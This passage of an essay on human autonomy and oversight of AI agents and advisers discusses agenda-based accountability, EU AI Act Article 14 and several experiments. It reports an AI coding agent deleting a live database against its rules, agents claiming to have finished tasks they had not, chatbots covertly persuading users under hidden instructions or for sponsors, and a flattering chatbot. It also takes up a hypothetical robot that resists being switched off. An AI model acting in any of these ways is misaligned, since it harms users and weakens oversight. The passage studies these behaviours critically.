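In the example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, either because the slot is taken or because the topic seems minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary, so over a week most of the refusals go to students. The leader cares about supervising her students and would object if she saw the pattern. The agent also sends a confidential, unpublished manuscript to several people who each have a plausible reason to read it, and it ends up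 circulating far more widely than she would allow.

She can inspect the agent's decisions for such patterns without reviewing every message. If the agent declined 18 of 24 requests from students and 4 of 16 from journalists, each refusal might look reasonable on its own, but a one-minute comparison would show that students were three times as likely to be turned away. She could then reserve four hours a week for students, require the agent to ask her before declining a student a second time, and forbid it to send unpublished work to anyone outside a named list.

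She did not have to think of all this at the start, and probably could not have. Her job already gave her duties to her students, collaborators and university, and Baum and his colleagues expect such roles to supply much of the first agenda. Through inspection, she then learns which commitments she forgot to write down and where two of them conflict. Inspection also gives other people a chance to complain. For example, a student who cannot get a meeting may notice the problem before she does.

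This account convincingly explains how she can govern her correspondence without reading it all. The harm builds up gradually, and she can repair most of it by apologising and arranging another meeting. The manuscript is a harder case, because she cannot make people forget what they have read.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the research leader wrote a careful agenda and inspected the results regularly, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. She was not negligent, so blaming her seems unfair. But it also seems wrong to tell the colleague who wrote the draft that there is nobody to ask about the exposure.

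Baum and colleagues reply with strict moral answerability, an idea Maximilian Kiener developed earlier. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation to the people who have standing to ask for one. This answerability is strict in the legal sense, which requires no proof of intention or negligence, so it applies even to someone who did nothing wrong. The leader may justify what happened, excuse it or apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she has no adequate answer.

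The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that nobody has this opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that although the leader had no chance to stop this particular leak, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. She took those precautions because leaks are harmful, so she was already responding to the reasons against them.

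This is a plausible way to close the responsibility gap, and it fits how people treat the owner of a dog that bites for the first time. Several people can also be fully answerable for the same harm, since one person's explanation does not make another's unnecessary. But a person can be answerable for something she did not control. The dog's owner owes the victim an explanation because the dog did something she did not control. Answering for an agent's action therefore does not show that the action expressed a person's own decision. It did so only if her agenda actually influenced what the agent did.

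### Four points of failure

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which the link between a person's agenda and an agent's behaviour can break. The examples from PocketOS apply their categories to Crane's account:

| Point of failure | What goes wrong | Secretary Agent | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person leaves something important out of the agenda | The leader never mentions her duty to her students | The rule that the agent quoted named one family of commands, and the deletion used another |
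| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into something the agent can use | The software reduces her duties to a ranked list of senders | The rules reached the model as text, with no matching limit on the token |
| Compliance | The agent acts against the agenda | It sends out a manuscript that it should have kept private | It deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the record with the agenda | She skips her weekly review | Unclear, since Crane does not say whether anyone had checked earlier sessions |

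The categories are useful for identifying who should answer for a failure. The user should answer for a careless agenda, and the provider for a system that failed to apply a reasonable one. At PocketOS, several parties may have to answer. Crane owed his customers an explanation because they relied on him to keep their bookings, though he can offer the excuse that he did not know how powerful the token was. Railway has to explain the missing confirmation step, and Cursor and Anthropic have to explain why the agent acted against its instructions.

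Marie Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quotes a popular comment that the accident was "100% this guy's fault", and considers it harsh but not entirely wrong. It is fair to criticise a company for leaving a token in a file where an agent can find it, and for relying on backups stored with the data. But "100%" implies that there is a fixed amount of fault to divide. Crane's carelessness, if it was that, does not excuse Railway for letting a single command immediately delete a customer's data.

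A narrower token would probably have protected PocketOS better than a more detailed agenda. The agent already had a rule that any sensible reader would have applied to the deletion, and it acted anyway. A token that could change only web addresses would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent did. Requiring a person to confirm the deletion of live data would also have stopped it, because that escalation condition does not depend on the agent noticing that it should stop.

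Inspection could not have prevented the loss, because the damage was complete after one action. Railway saved the data by restoring it. Reversibility therefore deserves more weight than Baum and colleagues give it. If a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, a person who inspects the agent's work once a day can still cancel it, but someone who inspects once a week may not be able to. If nobody can undo an action, the person has to decide beforehand, either by approving it or by making it impossible.

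### Unforeseen situations, luck and the appearance of control

No agenda can describe everything an agent will encounter. Baum and colleagues accept this, and ask only that people write down the reasons they can state and revise them as new cases arise. They compare such reasons to defaults that have exceptions. The research leader's agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, for instance, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. Escalation conditions are meant to cover situations too new for any default. But an instruction to ask when unsure helps only if the agent registers its uncertainty and acts on it, and the PocketOS agent guessed when it could have asked.

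Luck can also make accountability seem unfair. Two people could write equally careful agendas, but only one might meet a case that her agenda misses, and she alone would have to account for the disaster. Baum and colleagues reply that both were answerable for their agents from the start, and that the unlucky one can plead that she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. They add that accepting some bad luck is part of taking on a role. That seems right for the research leader and for Crane, but it is less comforting to the rental companies, which suffered the bad luck without having taken on the role.

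The most serious worry is that the agenda produces an illusion of control. A company could write an impressive document, store the agent's records and hold regular reviews without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their account cannot prevent this, but they say it makes the pretence easier to detect. An agenda that is just a flat list of rules, or an inspection that never leads to a revision, is a warning sign. Somebody has to look for these signs, though, and only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that they logged or audited what their agents did. Records can also be wrong. In tests cited by Baum and colleagues, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

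One experiment has compared advance rules directly with approval of each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the advance rules blocked less of the overreach than either alternative.

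Yan's result may be due to the study's design, in which three of the four categories contained both necessary and excessive actions. A rule that let the agent spend money on the trip might also allow a purchase the trip did not need, so people writing the rules had to either block useful work or allow some overreach. They also had only one simulated day, whereas Baum and colleagues expect people to learn from inspection and write better rules the next time. The result is therefore evidence against rules that people write once in broad categories, but it does not show whether revised rules would do better. Approval at the time of action did not work well either, since people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

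Baum and his colleagues think the record so far suggests that present agents don't meet their conditions, and conclude that people should postpone using agents for high-risk work until agents meet them. This makes their account more credible as a standard, but does little to reassure anyone already using an agent for such work.

### What people want to hand over

An agenda should reflect what its author wants to delegate, and people differ a good deal about that. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks, from finding recipes to getting help with emotional distress, and each person judged nine of them, one from each of nine areas of life. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health and professional work.

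People who trusted the agent or expected to save money were more willing to delegate. Those who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling were less willing. This matters for autonomy because even a perfectly reliable agent would not remove this reason for keeping the task. Someone who writes her own letters to a friend may care about having written them, and checking an agent's letters afterwards would not replace that.

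In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. Salerno and colleagues found something similar in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Most were comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but wanted stricter limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. They also wanted tools to distinguish what an agent has permission to do from what the user intended. The two differed at PocketOS, where the token permitted a deletion that nobody intended.

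How much independence people give AI agents may depend more on the person than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in eleven kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with only 2 per cent for differences between kinds of work. A provider's default agenda will therefore suit some users badly even if it suits the task. Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more independence. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes.

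These are mostly stated preferences. Participants in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted the final say, but the approval figures suggest that people who have it often approve actions without examining them. The participants' preferences are good evidence of which decisions an agent should refer to them, but weaker evidence that they will examine those decisions.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

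- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system safely to a halt.

These measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. An ordinary coding agent at a car-rental software company would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not have protected PocketOS's customers even in Europe.

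The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should therefore check which dates are in force for their kind of system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so it leaves room for rules set in advance. Baum and colleagues argue that their account is compatible with Article 14. Readable records help people monitor the system, an agenda written as reasons helps them interpret what it does, and escalation conditions and access limits help them intervene. They leave open whether a particular arrangement would comply, since that depends on the risks.

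Advance rules alone would probably not be enough, because a person must still be able to override the system and stop it while it is running, and written rules can't do that for her. Baum and colleagues also don't link any part of their account to the requirement on automation bias. People can trust an agent's records too readily when they inspect them, just as they can trust its actions too readily when they approve them. Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so an agenda could not replace their approval.

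The law can require a stop button and a person trained to press it, but the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee the person can still tell when to intervene. An organisation could test this by planting errors for its reviewers to catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If the reviewers miss most of them, as Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous commands, the organisation has formal oversight but not the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

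## AI advisers that shape people's choices

An AI adviser influences its user's judgement, whereas an AI agent that deletes the wrong database leaves its user able to recognise the mistake. The adviser chooses which options a person sees and which reasons come with them, and it can revise both after every click, faster than anyone could check what it left out. It may also have shaped the standards by which its user approves of it, much as an implant that lifts a patient's mood may have shaped her approval of the implant.

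Proposals for preserving autonomy here include improving how people inquire before they choose and redesigning the surroundings in which they choose.

### Koralus's dilemma

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) argues that people risk losing either their agency or their autonomy. He defines agency as the ability to pursue one's goals effectively, rather than the feeling of having acted, and autonomy as owning one's judgements about what is true and what to do. He argues that people who refuse AI help will lose agency because they will face more decisions than they can handle, often while competing with others who accept it. Those who accept it may lose autonomy as their priorities come increasingly from whoever designed the system, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

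In a lecture for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI*, Koralus says that AI raises productivity more when people involve it at higher levels of their thinking. Someone who hands over a goal gets more done than someone who dictates each step, but her own judgement also matters most at the level of goals.

The threat to agency is more plausible for a job applicant whose rivals all use AI than for someone choosing jam. Koralus accepts that it can be rational to settle for a good option without looking for the best one, so having many choices does not always overwhelm people.

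### From nudges to hypernudges

A nudge changes people's behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them. Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea with Richard Thaler, argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice comes in some form. Koralus replies that many choices turn out the same however someone words them, and that a setting nobody designed is no more a design than the uncharted Amazon is garden architecture. But he accepts that people need some defaults and that particular nudges can be justified.

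In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) defines a hypernudge as a nudge that software updates continuously from personal data. She contrasts Google Maps directions with a speed hump, which slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, Google Maps recalculates the route from her new position and the current traffic. A hypernudge adjusts to the person's behaviour, sends data back to its designer, and adjusts to trends across the whole population. One change to Facebook's software can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects a car or two at a time.

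Koralus gives several reasons why nudging becomes more dangerous at this scale:

- **Scrutiny.** Everyone who buys a sugary drink sees the same warning label and can argue about it. If an AI system shows each person a different message, they have no shared experience to argue about.
- **Scope.** A pension default affects one decision, but an AI assistant could influence nearly all of them.
- **Learning.** A nudge depends on its designer's model of the world. Workers with guaranteed pensions once did well by accepting what they were given, but that habit failed them when pensions changed. People who always choose through a central system get less practice at noticing such changes.
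- **Exploitation.** If millions of people rely on the same criteria, outsiders have more reason to manipulate them. Firms already sell services that help businesses appear in ChatGPT's answers.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it did worse on three further problems than those who had worked without it, and gave up more readily. Participants' pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so people with more at stake might have tried harder.

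Speed does not seem to be the main problem with AI advisers. A driver using Google Maps cannot check a city's traffic data before the next junction, but she chose the destination and will know whether she has reached it. A social media feed has no such destination. Yeung reports that the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at about 300, which the company's software had selected partly to keep people on the site. Users could not judge that selection without seeing the other 1,200. Reading posts does not require the feed to change so quickly, so it outpaces human supervision only because the company designed it that way.

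Yeung doubts that consent can make hypernudges legitimate. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that agreeing to the use of one's data is different from agreeing to be deceived. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food prominently because customers tend to choose what they see first. Customers who stayed would have accepted the method, though Yeung expects the sign to weaken the nudge.

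### Ordering dinner

Koralus gives the example of someone in a hurry who opens a food delivery app. Without prompting, he would order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would probably choose the same meal if he stopped to think. But a large banner shows what is most popular in his area today, and he orders that because he is afraid of missing out. The banner may be accurate, and popularity is some evidence of quality, but on reflection he would not consider fear of missing out a good reason for his choice.

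A hypernudge could do this more effectively. Suppose the app has learned that he gives in to fried chicken when he is tired, usually after 9 p.m. It could show him the banner only then, with a different picture the next night if he ignored it. He would have trouble noticing the pattern, because he sees one screen at a time and never sees what the app shows anyone else.

The kind of assistant Koralus wants would start with what the man thinks a dinner should provide. If he cares about vegetables and quick delivery, it could find the fish and ask only whether anything is different tonight. If he then remembers that a friend who dislikes fish is coming, he will change the order for a reason he accepts, even though the assistant's question prompted the change.

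Koralus calls the aim of such questioning "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for asking. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. He uses a familiar puzzle to show how a question can change someone's view without dictating the new one. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief, and someone asks about a person who correctly believes it is noon because a broken watch happens to show that time. Most people conclude that this person doesn't know the time and revise their definition, and the revision is their own even though someone else raised the question.

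People do not have to think through every choice before they act. A man who has stocked his fridge carefully can take the first thing he sees, because he would probably make the same choice after an hour's thought. On this account, a fast, unexamined choice can be autonomous if it would survive examination, so the account is useful for decisions that nobody has time to supervise.

### Who chooses the questions

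Asking too many questions would overwhelm people again. If an assistant asked five questions about each of forty choices a day, and each answer took 15 seconds, its user would spend 50 minutes a day answering. The assistant therefore has to leave out most questions, and whoever decides which ones it asks has much of a nudger's power. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), for example, describes an assistant that asks about a person's gut feelings, past experiences and practical constraints, then follows up on any argument that "lacks depth". The software therefore has to judge which of the user's reasons need more thought.

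Koralus would take the assistant's questions from communities that seek the truth about a subject, and let users choose which communities to join. He compares the assistant to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions but accepts that they may answer them differently. Users would own their assistants and keep their deliberations private, and competing developers would offer alternatives.

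These safeguards would make it harder for one company to steer everyone, but they would not help someone whose whole community avoids the question she most needs to consider. This is the worry behind relational accounts of autonomy. Competition may also favour assistants funded by advertisers, because they would probably be cheaper than assistants that served only their users. Yeung points out that people readily accept "free" services in exchange for their data.

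Koralus concedes that no particular sequence of questions distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist. They differ in their aim, since the sophist asks questions to win. A user may therefore be unable to tell from the conversation whether an assistant is helping her think or leading her to a sponsor's product. An auditor could find out by changing the sponsor and checking whether the questions change too.

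### Autonomy as a process

In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli, a researcher at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, describes autonomy as a process that depends on a person's brain, body and environment. He rejects the idea of an independent inner self that outside influences might corrupt. He places autonomy on a scale from 0 (complete determination) to 1 (self-determination). Chronic pain and an app that plays the next video automatically can both move someone along this scale by changing what she attends to.

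Cavalli thinks that AI systems "do not persuade so much as configure". A political speech has an author and a message that listeners can reject, whereas a feed changes what people encounter before they form an opinion about it. He wants to protect people by redesigning such environments, and would require companies to show that uncertain technologies are safe rather than users to prove harm.

He also describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters then handed them the other photo. Most did not notice, and explained a choice they had never made. This is also a problem for Koralus, because if people can sincerely defend a choice someone else made for them, an assistant that asks for their reasons after recommending something may only help them defend its recommendation. It would do better to ask before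 it recommends anything.

The main objection to Cavalli's account is that a scale gives no clear line between manipulation and ordinary influence. Friends, weather and advertising all affect what people do, and a manipulator could say that he had only moved someone from 0.6 to 0.55. Cavalli quotes the neuroethicist Eric Racine's point that the traditional idea keeps its moral force despite awkward facts because it is abstract. Cavalli replies that the law has always drawn sharp lines where reality has none, and that he wants to keep protections such as informed consent.

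Laws can draw a line on a continuous scale such as speed because people can measure it, but nobody can measure whether a person's autonomy is 0.6. It would be more practical to define manipulation by what the influencer does, such as hiding an aim that the person would object to, than by how much autonomy the victim has left. Cavalli notes that the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal or deceptive manipulation, which is also a rule about method. Cavalli's account is more useful for explaining why harmful surroundings matter even when they contain no lie.

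### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to change what millions of users believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants were given a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. This version could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary version, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

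Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, although the covert effect on the full three-question scale was just statistically significant.

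Covert persuasion was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it, 40 per cent of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income. The hidden instructions raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about

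0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many participants had last received a covert argument days or weeks earlier. They had planned another survey a month later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

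The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a few hidden instructions could easily change political opinions during ordinary use. However, it covered only one policy, which Americans rarely discuss. Velez and colleagues did not train a model to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Those with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company whose chatbot promoted a view more strongly might lose customers.

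Whether an influence respects autonomy depends on more than its size. A voter who sees that a chatbot is arguing with her can examine the argument and look for a reply, even if she changes her mind completely. A voter whose AI travel planner has secret political instructions has less chance to do this, and the company behind it wrongs her even if her opinion barely changes.

Open argument also has problems. The open chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, and it moved supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. Both groups may have benefited from hearing the other side, but the chatbot argued to win in each case, which Koralus would call rhetoric.

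### When people ask for advice

Covert influence is much stronger when people bring the decision to the adviser. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20 per cent of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance. They also asked participants which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the share of those answers that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

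| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Shoppers chose sponsored books 18 percentage points more often with the chatbot that hid its aim than with the search engine, and few people noticed. Most people probably care less about which e-book they get than about their political views, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But every shopper had to discuss books with the chatbot, whereas the voters seldom gave theirs a chance to discuss basic income. An adviser that people consult about everything would have many such chances, which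 is the situation Koralus fears.

In both experiments, open persuasion influenced people more than hidden persuasion. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, although Yeung quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that nudges "work best in the dark". The result supports her view that notices offer little protection, but for a different reason than hers, because people here saw the notice and mostly followed the advice anyway.

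Salvi and colleagues also let participants exchange their book for a dollar, once before they learned about the sponsorship and once after. About a third kept the book at first, and learning of the persuasion lowered that share by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have endorsed the choice, but the Lund experiment suggests that this does not prove the choice was their own.

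### Assistants that ask questions

The closest test of Koralus's alternative is *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT. In groups of three, 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, and it told participants who wanted facts to look them up. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

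The researchers used a language model to score each discussion on criteria such as the quality of the reasons given and respect for counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62 per cent of them scored above the typical video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. Written questions alone produced no detectable improvement, and people who answered them ended up with slightly more extreme views than people who had watched the video.

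The chatbot also led people to reconsider sooner. Before the discussion, 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end, all three groups had changed their views by about the same amount and in the same direction. This suggests the chatbot helped people think without steering them, though better discussions do not prove that people reached their conclusions autonomously.

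People may need other things from an adviser more than questions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Their chatbot tended to flatter, and gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial inclination than against it. People who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, although most of the experts surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. People also answered more accurately with the chatbot when a question had a correct answer.

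Conlon and Schwardmann found that this effect was larger when the chatbot stated more facts, but they found no link with how many questions it asked. So a good adviser would probably have to give information as well as ask questions. Li and colleagues' chatbot avoided the risk of slanting the facts by giving none, but Koralus's assistant would have to give some to help someone with an unfamiliar decision.

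## A machine that governs itself by reasons

Koralus's assistant would ask people for their reasons, but John Hooker, who teaches business ethics and operations research at Carnegie Mellon University, would put that question to the machine. Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a machine that truly governs itself cannot behave unethically. If he is right, such a machine could act at any speed without supervision, because a supervisor would have no wrong decisions to catch. Hooker and Kim (2019), in an article with the same title, set out the argument more briefly and consider how engineers might build such a machine.

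Their "true autonomy" is close to Kant's self-legislation and far from machine autonomy, which they call independence. A machine could be very independent without having any true autonomy.

### The robot that left the dishes

Hooker imagines a robot that does his housework. One day it leaves the dishes unwashed, and he asks why. The robot replies that its joints are starting to rust and that washing up would make the rust worse. Its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until he could apply a protective coating. If the robot can routinely hold conversations like this, Hooker thinks its owner can rationally regard it as an agent.

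This follows from his theory of action. Behaviour counts as an action if it has two explanations, one that cites causes, such as circuits or brain chemistry, and one that cites the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind. Holding your breath to stop the hiccups has both, since you may have heard that it works. The reasons don't have to be good, but it must be reasonable to attribute them to the agent, and they must be coherent enough to explain what the agent did.

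In some ways this test is easy to pass. The robot needs no feelings, and it can pass even if its owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. It also doesn't need a separate reason for each movement of its arm. People drive and brush their teeth largely by habit, and Hooker thinks they still exercise agency by choosing when to start. A fast machine could therefore run through a prepared sequence in an emergency, as long as it had reasons for using that sequence.

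*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends a similarly undemanding view of language models, on which imitating the steps of human reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning because it can produce new information. This helps Hooker answer the objection that a machine only pretends to reason, but he also needs the machine's reasoning to explain its actions.

### Why a convenient lie is not an action

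Hooker and Kim give the core of the argument in four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are just conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The third step relies on the idea that a reason is equally valid whoever has it. If convenience justifies my lie, it justifies anyone's. This idea is the basis for the generalisation principle, which requires that an agent can rationally believe its reasons would still make sense if everyone who had them acted the same way.

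Suppose a man lies simply because it is convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and his own would fail. By lying for this reason, he adopts a policy for everyone that would defeat his purpose, so he both adopts and rejects it. Hooker and Kim conclude that such a contradictory reason cannot explain what he did, and that his lie is therefore mere behaviour, like a hiccup.

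The principle permits some lies. When the Nazi police asked workers in an Amsterdam office building where Anne Frank's family was, the workers said they didn't know, although the family was hiding in the building. They lied to avoid revealing the hiding place, and they would still achieve that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them. A machine that followed this principle would therefore handle the case better than one with a simple rule against lying.

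### When the robot may use force

The same reasoning gives the robot a duty to respect other agents' autonomy. If Ann overrides Ben's decision for a particular reason, Ben could have the same reason to override hers. Since reasons apply to everyone, she is endorsing being overridden herself, which Hooker again regards as a contradiction.

The robot has to respect an "action plan", which is a decision together with its conditions. A pedestrian who wants to catch a bus plans to cross the road if the stop is on the other side and no car is coming. If she steps out in front of a car she has not noticed, the robot may pull her back, because her plan never included crossing in front of a car. A similar justification applies to aircraft that take over from their pilots.

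Hooker's principle of autonomy protects only ethical plans. An unethical plan has no coherent reasons behind it, so on his theory it is not an action plan, and preventing it does not violate anyone's autonomy. But any force used must be minimal, preventing only the unethical behaviour. Hooker and Kim would let a robot grab its owner's arm as she steals a phone. It could not lock her in a closet to stop her falsifying her tax return, because that would also prevent many innocent actions.

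They allow more interference when someone has given informed consent. For example, a patient who plans to travel next month might agree to surgery knowing that complications are possible. The patient now plans to travel only if there are none, so a robot surgeon whose operation leads to complications has not interfered with that plan.

These rules protect plans but not wishes. Hooker and Kim describe a robot that offers medicine to a woman in a nursing home, who refuses it and does not want the staff to know. They argue that the robot may usually tell the staff, because her wish for secrecy is only a desire. It needs her earlier consent if telling them would lead them to confine her when she plans to go out. But most people would say that control over who knows about her medicine is part of governing her own life, whether or not telling the staff would interfere with her plans.

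Speed widens this gap, because respect for people's existing plans protects them only weakly against a machine that always decides first. Suppose a program moves a woman's savings between investments every minute, before she has formed any plan for them. It may never interfere with a plan of hers, yet it makes nearly all the decisions about her money.

### What people would owe the robot

The principles apply to any agent, so the robot's owner has duties too. According to Hooker, he may not lie to it merely for convenience, throw it out because he wants a new one, or lock it in a closet while he is on holiday if it has been behaving properly. These duties come from the robot's agency. Hooker doubts that people owe machines anything because of pleasure or pain, since machines as we normally think of them are too unlike sentient animals.

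If the robot wrecks the living-room furniture between chores, the owner can install a fix that stops only the wrecking. He may also switch it off for repair, because a fully autonomous robot would agree to this in order to carry out its duties, but he may not scrap it. Hooker accepts that this could leave people with a growing number of obsolete machines they cannot get rid of. Designers might make the machines mortal, but a machine clever enough to be autonomous might also be clever enough to repair itself.

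The argument about repair creates a problem for anyone who wants an off switch. A robot that refuses to be switched off may have a good ethical reason, or it may not be truly autonomous, and its owner may not be able to tell which. The owner needs to be able to stop it before settling that question, because the robot could do damage in the meantime.

Hooker proposes that we stop asking who is responsible. He thinks causes determine everything an agent does, so it is hard to say how far a criminal who grew up with abuse and gangs is responsible for his crimes. When people hold someone responsible, they really need a way to encourage good behaviour, and incentives work because behaviour has causes. If a robot wrecks the furniture, people should repair the robot and, where this helps, make its manufacturer pay, even if the manufacturer took every precaution. American law already does this for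 defective products.

This removes the responsibility gap by denying that anything is missing. That would work well enough for ordinary products such as sofas, but a payment from the manufacturer would hardly have satisfied Dennis White, who blamed the Army after a Patriot missile killed his son. Hooker could reply that demanding explanations is itself a useful incentive, but then he would be keeping most of what people mean by responsibility.

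### What the definition leaves open

The argument is least convincing where it moves from what a reason would justify to what the agent decides. At an auction, I can recognise that my rival has as good a reason to bid higher as I do, without deciding that she should win. A con artist similarly relies on most people being honest and doesn't want others to copy him. Hooker grants that others might not copy him, but says his reasons are still inconsistent with the assumption that they do. That may show that the lie is unjustified, but Hooker also has to show that the reasons fail to *explain* it. They seem to explain it very well, since detectives catch people by working out such reasons.

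Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that human beings are supposed to be autonomous, yet wars and discrimination continue in every generation. A machine that imitated human autonomy would presumably do wrong too. Hooker's answer is that people do not exercise their autonomy when they discriminate. But if people can be agents and still lapse into mere behaviour whenever they do wrong, so can a robot, and its capacity for autonomous action does not guarantee how it will act.

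Only a machine that never lapses would be ethical by definition, and people would still have to find out whether a particular machine is like that. Similarly, someone who calls only honest accountants "true accountants" still has to find out whether her own is stealing. The original dilemma therefore returns when people try to decide whether a given machine qualifies. Hooker accepts that some machines, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and that people will need safeguards against malfunction.

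His proposal could still help when machines act too fast for people to supervise. People might spend months examining a machine's reasons and then let it act in milliseconds, which would be a form of prior authorisation. But this requires a reliable way to find out what its reasons are.

### The true reason for a siren

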